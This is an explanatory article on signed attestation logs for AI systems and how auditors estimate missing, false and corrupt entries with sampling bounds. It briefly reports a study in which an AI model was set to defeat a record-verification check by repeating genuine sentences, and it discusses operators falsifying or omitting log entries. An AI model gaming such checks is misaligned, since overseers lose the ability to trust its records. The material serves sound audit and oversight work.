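# Error rates in cryptographically signed records of AI system state: missing events, false entries and failed verification

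## What a signed attestation of an AI system's state contains

An attestation is a signed statement about a system's state or one of its actions, made so that someone else can check it. For an AI system, the statement can identify the model that was running, the software around it, the instructions in force, or a step taken by an AI agent (a model acting through software tools). Operators collect these statements in a log that regulators, customers or courts may later want to rely on. Some of the demand for these logs comes from law. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents and cites Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events.

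A plain log would be enough if everyone trusted the operator. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists the operator as a possible adversary because the operator might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it has deployed. Signatures and special hardware make this harder, but a signed log can still omit an event that happened, include one that didn't, or contain an entry that fails verification. Estimating how often each of these errors occurs requires some knowledge of what an attestation contains.

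In a hypothetical example, an operator that runs AI models on a cluster of servers tells an auditor that it attested every model load on the cluster in one month, 10,000 in total. A load happens when a server reads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into memory and prepares to answer requests. Each load is an event, meaning something that happened and that the logging rule requires the operator to record. An entry is one record in the log. The audited party is the operator together with its software. The auditor is a verifier, meaning anyone who checks the log without taking the audited party's word for it.

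### What "state" can mean

In the narrowest sense, an AI system's state is the model itself, which an attestation identifies by a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. The hash can therefore identify a weights file of many gigabytes without revealing anything useful about the weights.

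A hash of a model's weights is much better evidence of the model's identity than a name, because a verifier who holds a copy of the approved weights can recompute the hash but has no such way to check a name. Sharif's format requires the version of the agent software but makes the model identifier optional, and that identifier is text, such as a product name. A record can therefore conform to the format without identifying the model, and any name it does include is whatever someone configured the software to write.

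The weights do not settle how a system behaves, however. The same model acts differently under a different system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's input), so a useful attestation usually covers more. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, includes the program that runs the model, the weights, the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the security settings. For agents, the interesting part is often the action. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put eight things into each record:

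- the action that the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic guardrail, with the version of the policy in force
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had consulted
- hashes of the agent's code
- the identity of any other agent that delegated the task

The model's reasoning is deliberately left out of the attestation, partly because reasoning varies between providers and versions and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

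An attestation can also cover a model's training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform of the same name that signs hashes of the datasets, the trained model and its metrics, along with a description of the training environment.

Suppose that each entry for the 10,000 loads holds the server's identity, the time, the hash of the weights, the version of the serving software, the hash of the system prompt and a hardware measurement (explained below). Such an entry covers what the server loaded but not the answers the model then gave.

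### The signature

A signer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by NIST, the US standards institute, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which is the property that matters most to an auditor. However, the check establishes only which key was used. Attributing the signature to the key's owner assumes that nobody else had the key, because a stolen key produces equally valid signatures.

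To sign a record in Sharif's format, the software writes out every field except the signature in one fixed layout, hashes the resulting bytes, signs the hash with the agent's private key, and attaches the signature to the record. The fixed layout is essential because two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order, or the same number in a different notation, and the hashes will then differ even though nobody has tampered with the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary encoding with strict rules for this reason.

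### Measurement by hardware

If the operator's ordinary software computes the hash, the operator can sign the hash of the approved weights while the server loads different ones. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it loaded. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions. The processor shields the area's memory from the operating system and the cloud provider's control software. At launch, it also hashes the code and configuration, and this hash is called the measurement. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere obtains a signed measurement and checks it.

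Bicakci's proposal illustrates the need for signed attestations with a public funding agency that wants a language model to help score grant proposals. If applicants could see the model and the rubric, they would tailor their proposals to score well, so the agency keeps both confidential. But an applicant who appeals against a low score deserves evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it had declared.

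Under the proposal, the agency first publishes a reference manifest, a signed list of the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime. When the trusted execution environment starts, the processor measures those same components and produces a report:

A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

Here M is the measurement, ‖ means the items are joined end to end, and the nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent. The processor signs with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks that the signature is valid under those certificates, that M matches the manifest, and that the nonce is the one it sent. If the agency had substituted another model, M would not match the manifest and the check would fail.

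The report covers the launch, and each proposal has its own signature. The environment creates a new signing key, which the report certifies, and uses it to sign a bundle of data. The bundle contains hashes of the applicant's original file, of a cleaned version without hidden text that might carry instructions to the model, and of the full model input. It also contains the scores and their hash, the measurement, the report, and a timestamp from an outside authority. If an official changed a score afterwards, the signature would no longer verify.

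Bicakci acknowledges the system's weaknesses. The cleaning step runs outside the protected area, so the verifier has to trust the logging at that stage. An agency that keeps its own manifest has a conflict of interest because it decides what counts as the right configuration, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian. The system is also only a design, with no measured running costs.

The nonce prevents replay, such as an operator presenting Monday's good report again on Friday. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, describes two alternatives. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a trustworthy clock, and many trusted execution environments have no internal clock. The other is an epoch identifier, a value that a third party sends to everyone at intervals and that each signer copies into its reports.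 At ten thousand loads a month, or about 14 an hour, a nonce for every load would require the verifier to be reachable at all hours and to remember each nonce until the report came back. An epoch identifier avoids that but shows the time of signing less precisely.

None of these methods shows when the measurement was taken. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. Suppose a server measures its model at eight, swaps in another model at ten without measuring again, and answers a challenge at noon. The noon report has a fresh nonce but still contains the eight o'clock measurement. To record model loads, the operator therefore needs to take a new measurement at each load, not just sign again.

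Vandendriessche and colleagues avoid the need for special hardware by locking down the whole training platform. Users may upload data and settings but cannot run their own code, and the platform does the hashing and signing. They object to trusted execution environments because of their cost, dependence on particular chips and history of vulnerabilities. Their design requires trust in whoever runs the platform instead of the chip's manufacturer, which is reasonable if the operator is a neutral body and much less so if it is the audited party.

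### A log with four entries

A log needs more than individually signed reports. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) explains that records can each verify on their own, yet the operator can delete some, reorder others or create new ones late, and the set will look just as valid. Operators therefore link the entries to each other.

The simplest link is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 3, and a verifier who checks the chain finds the mismatch. The verifier has to check every entry, though, which is tedious for a long log and awkward for a confidential one.

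A Merkle tree allows shorter proofs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one in *RFC 9162*, the second version of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. For the four loads the tree looks like this:

- a, b, c and d are the hashes of entries 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- g is the hash of a and b together.
- h is the hash of c and d together.
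- k, the root, is the hash of g and h together.

Every entry feeds into k, so a change to any of them changes k. (The specification puts a different marker byte in front of entries and of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator provides the entry and two hashes, d and g. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with k. Entries 1, 2 and 4 stay private. The proof grows very slowly as the log grows. For 10,000 entries, it needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256.

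A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose the verifier recorded the root g when the log had two entries. The log now has four entries, and the operator presents the root k. The proof is the single hash h. The verifier combines g with h and should get k. If the operator had altered entry 1 since then, it could find no value for h that combines with g to give k.

The check takes a little more if the verifier last looked when there were three entries and the root was the hash of g and c together. The operator supplies c, d and g. The verifier rebuilds the old root from g and c and the new root from all three, and both must match.

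### Checkpoints and witnesses

The chain and the tree share a weakness. An operator who holds the whole log and the signing key can change entry 2, recompute the hashes that depend on it and sign the log again. The new log will pass verification, so only an outsider who kept a record of the old one can detect the change.

A checkpoint is a signed commitment to the whole log at a given length, kept by another party so that later edits to the log can be detected. In Certificate Transparency, where it is called a signed tree head, it consists mainly of the number of entries, the root hash, a time and the log's signature. Mih's version also includes the size and commitment of the previous checkpoint. A checkpoint is small enough to publish every hour, and it reveals nothing about the entries except how many there are and how quickly they accumulate.

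The party that keeps the checkpoints is called a witness. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the last one it accepted, and signs only if the proof holds. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature as a statement that, at the stated time, the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen had this root. An operator can keep two versions of a log, each consistent with itself, and show them to different customers. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol does not prevent this. Because a witness remembers the last checkpoint it accepted, it will refuse to sign a conflicting version, provided that the operator does not also run the witness.

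If the cluster's operator publishes a checkpoint every hour, it can backdate an entry by at most an hour plus the witness's delay, because an entry added after that would be missing from the checkpoint that should cover it. Entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint don't yet have this protection. Mih's draft and Sharif's are both works in progress, not standards.

Computing time and storage are weak reasons to skip any of this. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their full system, which combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event on synthetic workloads. At that rate, recording 10,000 loads would take about half a second of computing and five megabytes of storage. These figures exclude the time needed to hash a large weights file, which is likely to be longer.

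### What a successful check proves

Say the auditor picks entry 4,217 of the 10,000. She checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with the list of approved configurations, and confirms that the nonce or epoch identifier belongs to the right time. She hashes the entry, combines it with the 14 hashes of its inclusion proof, and compares the result with the root in the month's last checkpoint. Then she checks the operator's and the witness's signatures on that checkpoint, and every check passes.

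The person checking the record now knows that a particular key signed its bytes and that the bytes have not changed since the first witnessed checkpoint that covered them. If she also trusts the manufacturer's keys, the processor's firmware and the service that checked the report, she has good evidence that the server started with the approved configuration.

A signature does not make the signed data true. A field filled in by ordinary software, such as the server's name, is only as reliable as that software. Mih calls the extreme case a "perfectly witnessed set of false records". Similarly, the system described by Bindschaedler and colleagues protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine but offers no assurance about those written afterward. Even a true measurement establishes only a narrow fact. Bicakci points out that a badly trained model will keep producing bad evaluations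 even when it is accurately attested.

The auditor also does not know whether any entries are missing. Mih claims "completeness" for a witnessed log, meaning that nobody has removed entries from the committed sequence, but he says such a log cannot show that the producer appended every record it created. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not attempt completeness. Even if all 10,000 entries passed the auditor's check, she would not know whether every load was recorded, because the operator's claim was about loads and the 10,000 in the checkpoint is the number of entries.

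## Three kinds of error and how each is counted

To check whether a log is complete and true, an auditor has to compare the loads that took place with the entries the operator's software wrote. Nobody seems to have published a model that combines all three kinds of error for AI systems. But financial auditors, reliability engineers and map-makers have each worked out parts of one, and these fit together fairly well.

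### Matching loads with entries

The auditor starts with the month's model loads on the cluster and the log's entries for that month. She also needs a matching rule, which is a test for whether an entry describes an event. For model loads, the rule might require the same server, the same hash of the weights and a time within one minute of the load. She then pairs loads with entries, using each load and each entry at most once.

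Whatever is left over or damaged is one of three errors:

- An omission is an event with no entry.
- A commission is an entry that verifies although the event or state it describes did not occur.
- A corruption is an entry that fails verification because its data, hash or signature do not match.

An entry verifies if its hash, its signature and its place in the log are all correct. The auditor applies this test before any matching, so an entry that is both damaged and false counts once, as a corruption. A damaged entry is often still legible enough to show which load it belongs to, in which case the load doesn't count as an omission. Otherwise, the load will also look like an omission. Checkpoints can be corrupt too, and one bad checkpoint can cast doubt on every entry it covers, so the auditor should report corrupt checkpoints separately from the rate for entries.

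Suppose that the cluster did perform 10,000 loads, as the operator claims, but that the log has only 9,960 entries. Someone who knew everything that happened that month could sort them as follows. (All the figures for the cluster are illustrative.)

| | Loads | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entry verifies and matches a load | 9,930 | 9,930 |
| Entry belongs to a real load but fails verification | 10 | 10 |
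| Load has no entry | 60 | 0 |
| Entry verifies but matches no load | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,960 |

The omission rate is 60 out of 10,000 loads, or 0.60%. The commission rate is 20 out of 9,960 entries, or 0.20%, and the corruption rate is 10 out of 9,960 entries, or 0.10%.

An auditor who compared only the totals might conclude that 40 records were missing. In fact 90 items are wrong, and the false entries conceal some of the missing ones. When every corrupt entry belongs to a real load, as here, the arithmetic is:

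loads − entries = omissions − commissions

This gives 60 − 20 = 40. The operator could make the totals match by adding 40 more false entries, but 130 items would then be wrong. Comparing totals takes little effort and is worth doing because a large gap means that something is wrong, but a small gap is very weak evidence that the log is sound.

Some users of the log will care more about how many loads lack a usable record. That number is 70, or 0.70% of loads, made up of 60 missing entries and ten corrupt ones. It is reasonable to report this figure under its own name, but counting the corrupt entries as omissions would mix up failures to write entries with damage to entries that were written.

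### Why the denominators differ

The omission rate is a share of events because each event is an opportunity to leave something out. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) likewise defines the probability of an error by plant staff as the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of opportunities for it. It defines an omission as a failure to perform a task or a step. Commission is broader there than it is for a log, since it covers doing a step incorrectly, adding a step, and acting out of order or at the wrong time.

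Their formula works less well for added steps. Nobody can list all the opportunities to do something that wasn't asked for, and Swain and Guttmann call these extraneous acts the weak link of human reliability analysis. False entries pose the same problem, because there is no sensible count of the loads that didn't happen. A practical substitute is to divide by the number of entries, which the auditor can count. This gives the share of entries that are false, which someone who relies on an entry wants to know.

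Swain and Guttmann also stopped using the term "human error rate", although they thought it correct, because some readers believed that a rate had to involve time. The three rates for a log are proportions and do not involve time either.

Map-makers face both errors when they classify land from images and check the result against reference data. *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, a reference article from UCGIS, a university consortium for geographic information science, defines omission error as a share of the area that belongs to a class in the reference data. Commission error is a share of the area that the map assigns to the class. In a worked example from the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH), the reference data has 457 pixels of hardwood forest and the map has 425, of which 343 match. The map therefore misses 114 of 457 pixels, or 24.9%, and wrongly labels 82 of 425,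 or 19.3%.

For the cluster, the two denominators are so close that swapping them would barely change the results. They differ more when a log is badly incomplete. If a log had 4,000 entries, all true, for 10,000 loads, dividing the 6,000 missing loads by the number of entries would give 150%, although only 60% of the loads are missing.

### The number that the log cannot supply

The auditor can read the number of entries from the last checkpoint, but she has to find the number of loads somewhere else. A proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies here. Suppose two months leave byte-identical logs. In the first month, the cluster performed only the logged loads, and in the second it performed 5,000 more that the operator's software did not record. Any procedure that reads only the log must return the same answer for both months, so if it confirms that the log is complete,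 it is wrong about the second. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not help, because an unrecorded load changes none of them.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Real operators might do both, but the conclusion still holds, because this only increases the number of possible histories behind a given log. The auditor needs a second record of the same events, written by someone or something the audited party does not control. If another company runs the storage service from which the servers fetch their weights, its download records might fill this role, provided that every load requires a download.

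Financial auditors separate false entries from missing ones. *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on assessing the risk of misstatement, lists assertions that auditors use to consider what could be wrong in the accounts. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened and concern the organisation. Completeness means that the organisation has recorded every event it should have. A commission is a failure of occurrence, and an omission is a failure of completeness. None of the standard's assertions about transactions corresponds to corruption, presumably because ledger entries do not usually carry signatures that can fail.

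ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its exam candidates to test the two assertions in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales occurred, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test whether the ledger is complete, she starts from customer orders and looks for the entries. On the cluster, she would estimate the commission rate by sampling entries and looking for each one in the second record. She would estimate the omission rate by sampling loads from the second record and looking for their entries, because a sample of entries can't include a load that has no entry.

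Sometimes no second record exists. The IAASB gives the example of a telecommunications company, whose revenue depends on calls that leave nothing for an auditor to observe. Auditors typically test the company's controls instead, to see whether its systems capture each call correctly and pass it to billing. An auditor could similarly test the cluster's logging software. She would learn how it behaved during the tests, but she would still not have a count of the month's loads.

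### Borderline cases

Many entries are not clearly right or wrong. The auditor should decide how to count them before she sees the data, because afterwards both she and the operator will know which choice gives the lower error rate.

Suppose a server loads a model at 23:58 on the last day of the month, and the software writes the entry at 00:04. If the auditor selects loads by the time of loading and entries by the time of writing, she will find an omission in one month and a commission in the next, although nothing is wrong. ISA 315 has a separate assertion, cutoff, for events recorded in the wrong period. The easiest solution is to assign the entry to the month of its load and set a deadline for writing it, say an hour after the load. A load whose entry misses the deadline counts as an omission, but the late entry is not a commission, because the load did happen.

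Duplicates are usually accidental, as when software receives no confirmation and writes the entry again. If both copies have the same identifier for the load, the auditor can merge them before matching. If the identifiers differ, the log shows two loads when only one happened, and the extra entry counts as a commission.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Hearsay*, when they compared the records of AI agents with a ledger kept outside the agent's software. Their original check tested only whether each piece of the record had a counterpart in the ledger, and an AI model that they set to defeat it succeeded by repeating genuine sentences. They then let each genuine piece account for only one piece of the record, which stopped the repeats but caused false alarms on a few clean records. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, instead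 treats the outcome of the check as indeterminate when two records share an identity, and their order of arrival cannot be used to decide which one counts.

An entry with one wrong field is harder to classify, and ISA 315 again has a separate assertion for it, called accuracy. The matching rule has to specify which fields matter. If the software misspells the server's name but gets everything else right, the entry still describes the load, and the auditor can match the two and note the mistake. A wrong hash of the weights is much more serious because the entry then describes a load of a different model, which never happened.

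Suppose the wrong hash is deliberate. The server loads an unapproved model, and the operator's software signs an entry for the approved one. Strict matching counts one omission, because the real load has no entry, and one commission, because the signed entry matches no real load. Dai and colleagues treat this single act as one error, a rewrite. They reserve "omission" for a piece removed from the record and "fabrication" for an added piece that never happened. Map-makers count such an error twice. SERVIR-Amazonia's *Introduction to Map Validation*, a tutorial that uses flood maps as its example, notes that an omission from one class is also a commission in another. This is unavoidable on a map because every pixel must have a label, but an operator can drop a log entry without inventing another.

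For a log, it seems better to count a rewrite in both the omission rate and the commission rate, because no entry truthfully records the load and a false entry exists. The auditor should also report the number of these pairs, in case someone adds the rates together. If five of the cluster's 20 false entries were rewrites of five of its 60 missing loads, the 90 wrong items would come from 85 incidents. Comparing totals would miss every rewrite, because each one replaces a true entry with a false one.

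Some systems sign a measurement at fixed intervals instead of at each change. Suppose a server signs measurements at 9:00 and 10:00, with the approved model in memory both times, but runs a different model from 9:10 to 9:50. If the logging rule requires only hourly measurements, both entries are true and none is missing, so all three error rates are zero. If the rule requires an entry for every load, the log omits two events, the load of the other model and the reload of the approved one. Readers therefore need to know what the operator had to record before they can interpret a low error rate.

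A replayed attestation is a commission, because the later load it supposedly describes did not happen. It is not a corruption, because its data and signature are intact, even though a nonce check would expose it. If the server did load a model at the later time, that load has no entry of its own and is also an omission. An attestation borrowed from another company's cluster is classified the same way as a replayed one. The load was real, but ISA 315's occurrence assertion also requires events to concern the organisation under audit.

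It can also be unclear whether an event belonged in the log. In a teaching example by Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an AI agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The log may have dropped the fourth, or the agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log. But a person might have sent it from the same account, in which case it did not belong in the agent's log. Zhao leaves the email undecided until another record shows who sent it.

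Finally, entries can be lost after they are written. If a disk failure destroys one day of the cluster's entries, that day's loads count as omissions, even if an old checkpoint shows that the entries once existed. This would add about 330 omissions and raise the rate from 0.60% to roughly 3.9%. The auditor should report the loss separately, since a single disk failure is little evidence of how the logging software performs on other days.

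If a day of the second record is lost, the auditor has nothing to match that day's log entries against, even if the log is perfect. Counting those entries as true or false would be a guess. Zhao advises returning a verdict of undecidable and reporting the loss as a separate finding. Abak's format likewise has separate results for a failed check and a check with missing evidence.

### How the unit changes the rate

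Even after the auditor has settled all these cases, the same 60 missing loads can produce very different rates. Suppose the cluster has 20 servers and the month has 30 days, for a total of 14,400 machine-hours. The loads come in 500 sessions of 20, each running on one server within one clock hour. A session or machine-hour counts as faulty if at least one of its loads has no entry. The result then depends on whether the missing loads fall in 60 different sessions or fill three entire sessions.

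| Unit | Number in the month | Faulty, if losses are spread out | Faulty, if losses are bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 10,000 | 60 (0.60%) | 60 (0.60%) |
| Session | 500 | 60 (12%) | 3 (0.60%) |
| Machine-hour | 14,400 | 60 (0.42%) | 3 (0.02%) |

The session rate can be high because a session of 20 loads counts as faulty if even one load is missing from the record. If each load independently had a 0.6% chance of going unrecorded, the expected share of faulty sessions would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^20, or about 11%. The machine-hour rate is low mainly because most machine-hours contain no loads to miss. An operator could therefore make the software look more reliable by reporting the machine-hour rate, and the figure would still be accurate.

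The right unit to count depends on the claim. This operator claimed to have attested every load, so the auditor should count loads. A customer who needs a full account of one session would care more about the share of sessions with a gap. The unit also affects how to read published results. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model write and run code, saved records that lacked at least one of the model's tool calls on 19 of 28 runs. The share of calls that went missing could be much smaller.

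## Confidence bounds from a sample of checked records

An auditor who has both the log and a second record in machine-readable form should compare them in full. This is often impractical, because the storage company may answer questions about particular downloads but refuse to hand over all its records, or a person may have to read every entry. The auditor then checks a random sample and calculates an upper confidence bound, which is a limit on how high the error rate in the whole log could plausibly be. The method for calculating the bound puts it at or above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples.

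An auditor seldom needs a sample to measure the corruption rate, because a computer can verify 10,000 hashes and signatures quickly. A sample is needed when the log is confidential and the operator will disclose only the entries the auditor picks.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor samples entries to check for commission and corruption, and samples events from the second record to check for omission. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), a guide to auditing federal bodies, similarly has auditors sample from a shipping log to test whether shipments have been billed.

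If the storage company failed to record 200 of the loads, no sample from its records can include them, so the bound covers only the recorded loads. For this reason, under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), which covers audit sampling, auditors should obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

A random number generator is the safest way to choose the items. IAASA also accepts systematic selection, such as every 40th entry from a random starting point, but warns about patterns in the population. If the cluster's 20 servers loaded models in strict rotation, every 40th entry would come from the same server. Haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a structured method, is not suitable for a statistical sample, even if she tries hard to avoid bias. The auditor should also draw her numbers after the operator has published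 the month's last checkpoint, so that the operator cannot alter the chosen entries first.

### When the sample contains no errors

Let p be the share of entries that are wrong. An entry picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n entries are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a clean sample unlikely. The upper bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean sample falls to a small value α that the auditor has chosen in advance:

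(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. If the auditor checks 300 entries and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of samples of this size would contain at least one error.

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of checks. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 checks the shortcut gives 1.00%. For 30 checks it gives 10%, compared with the exact answer of 9.5%.

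The confidence bounds hold even if errors are related to each other, as long as the auditor selects single entries at random and draws conclusions only about the log she sampled. Relationships between errors matter if she samples whole sessions or wants to predict next month's rate.

The formula does assume that she could pick the same entry twice, which she would not do in practice. For a log of known size, the hypergeometric distribution corrects this. If D of the log's N entries are wrong, then:

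P(no errors in the sample) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The auditor finds the largest number of wrong entries, D, for which the chance of a clean sample is still above 5%. In the cluster's log of 9,960 entries, that chance is 5.1% with 97 wrong entries and 4.9% with 98, so the bound is 97 entries, or 0.97%.

That is barely lower than 0.99%, and IAASA tells auditors that the size of a large population has little if any effect on the sample size they need. Population size matters more in a small log. After 300 clean checks in a log of 500 entries, the bound is three entries, or 0.6%. The function documented in PracTools' *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit*, written for the statistical language R, takes population size as an input, so an auditor need not do this calculation by hand.

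A bound on the error rate can still allow many errors. In a log of a million entries, 300 checks that find no errors would again give an upper bound of 0.99%, which allows up to about 9,900 entries with errors.

### When it contains some

Suppose the auditor picks 300 loads from the storage company's records and finds that two have no entry in the log. The observed omission rate is 0.67%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher. The Clopper-Pearson method, usually known as the exact method, extends the reasoning above. It finds the rate at which the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in n checks falls to α:

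Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α, summed from i = 0 to k

With two errors in 300 checks, the one-sided 95% bound is 2.08%. Auditors usually look this bound up in a table. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives upper limits of 1.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.6% for zero, one, two and three errors in 300. "Overreliance" means trusting a control more than it deserves. The shortcut also works for one, two or three errors, with 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 in place of 3.

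An auditor who also wants a lower limit can split the 5% between the two ends. For the same sample, this gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.08% to 2.39%. If the true error rate were at the lower limit, only 2.5% of samples would contain two or more errors.

The Wilson interval is an alternative that needs no iteration:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of errors, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval or 1.645 for a one-sided bound. For two errors in 300, the two-sided interval runs from 0.18% to 2.40%, and the one-sided bound is 1.99%.

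The exact method's intervals contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, and usually more often, which makes them somewhat wide. Wilson's method is closer to the stated level on average but can fall short at particular rates. For example, after 300 checks with no errors, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.89%. If the true rate were 0.90%, about one sample in 15 would have no errors, and the Wilson bound would be too low each time, which is more often than the one in 20 that 95% confidence allows. An auditor who promises at least 95% coverage should use the exact method, although Wilson's is good for summarising an experiment.

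The simplest textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is a bad choice for rare errors. If 300 checked records contain no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the checks had proved the whole log clean.

The auditor also has to decide how to treat items she cannot check. GAO and IAASA both say to count such an item as an error if no suitable alternative check exists. Suppose the storage company has lost the records for four of 300 sampled entries and the other 296 are fine. Counting the four as errors gives a bound of 3.1%, while dropping them gives 1.0%. A bound should allow for the worst case, especially when the audited party might gain from the loss of the evidence. An entry without evidence may well be true, and Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" remains right for that entry alone.

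IAASA allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has given her a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative of the rest of the population. Operators will sometimes argue that an error was a one-off and should not count, but their assurance that somebody has since fixed the bug would not be enough.

### What the confidence level means

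For a 95% bound of 0.99%, the 95% is how often the method would give a correct bound over many samples, not the probability that the true rate is below 0.99%.

Suppose that 100 operators each have a true error rate of 1.5%, and that a different auditor checks 300 entries from each. On average, about one of the 100 samples will contain no errors, and its auditor will report a bound of 0.99%. The other auditors will find at least one error and report bounds of 1.57% or more. About 99% of the bounds will therefore cover the true rate, as intended, but every bound reported from an error-free sample will be too low.

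To state a probability for this particular log, the auditor would have to say how likely she thought each error rate was before she drew the sample. If she had thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, 300 clean checks would give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%, the same figure as before. Few people would believe that about a real log, though. An auditor who knew that the operator had falsified records last year should be less reassured by a clean sample than one who knew nothing, even though both would compute the same confidence bound.

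The confidence level accounts only for chance in which records were sampled, not for a mistake in the matching rule, an incomplete second record or a careless check.

### Errors too rare for a sample

If one entry in a log of 10,000 is false, a random sample of 300 includes it 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to check 9,500 entries. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a single false entry, which can matter a great deal for an AI system. For example, an operator could run an unapproved model once and sign a record for the approved one.

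A sample can easily miss errors even when they are not so rare. The cluster's log has 20 false entries, a commission rate of 0.20%, and 54% of samples of 300 would contain none of them. An auditor with such a sample would correctly report that the rate is at most 0.97%, but she would not have learned that any false entries exist.

If the auditor has reason to suspect part of the log, she should check a larger share of that part. If she suspected one of the cluster's 20 servers, for example, she could check all of its roughly 500 entries. IAASA calls dividing the population in this way stratification, and warns that results from one part apply only to that part. She would still need a random sample from the other 19 servers to draw any conclusions about them.

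### Choosing a sample size

Financial auditors choose a sample size by first setting a tolerable rate of deviation. IAASA defines this as a rate that the auditor wants an appropriate level of assurance that the actual rate does not exceed. If she plans to accept the log only when the sample is clean, the number of checks follows from the same formula as before:

n = ln α / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

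At 95% confidence, an auditor needs 59 checks for a tolerable error rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A rate of 0.01% would require about 30,000 checks, roughly three times the number of entries in the cluster's log, so the auditor would have to use the hypergeometric version and check nearly all of the log.

Published practice is at the lenient end of this range. GAO's auditors generally tolerate an error rate of 5% when they test whether transactions comply with the law. They sample at least 58 items for 95% confidence, one fewer than the formula gives, or at least 32 for 80% confidence if they have found the organisation's compliance controls effective. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office at the US housing department, accepts tolerable rates of 5% to 10%.

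A 5% tolerance would allow 500 unrecorded loads on the cluster. That seems far too many if the log is meant to rule out unapproved models, and an auditor should not adopt 5% just because it is customary in another field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, each relying less on the company's own information than the one below. Someone would still have to translate such a level into a tolerable error rate for a log, and that rate ought to depend on how much harm one missing or false entry could do.

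Accepting a log only if its sample contains no errors means fewer records to check, but it often rejects fairly good logs. IAASA notes that a higher expected error rate calls for a larger sample. The plans below all use a tolerable error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, and the last column shows the chance that a log with a true error rate of 0.2% passes.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Checks needed | Chance that the log passes |
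|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

Under the smallest plan, a log with an error rate one-fifth of the allowed maximum still fails almost half the time. If a failure has serious consequences for the operator, the larger samples are probably worth the extra checking.

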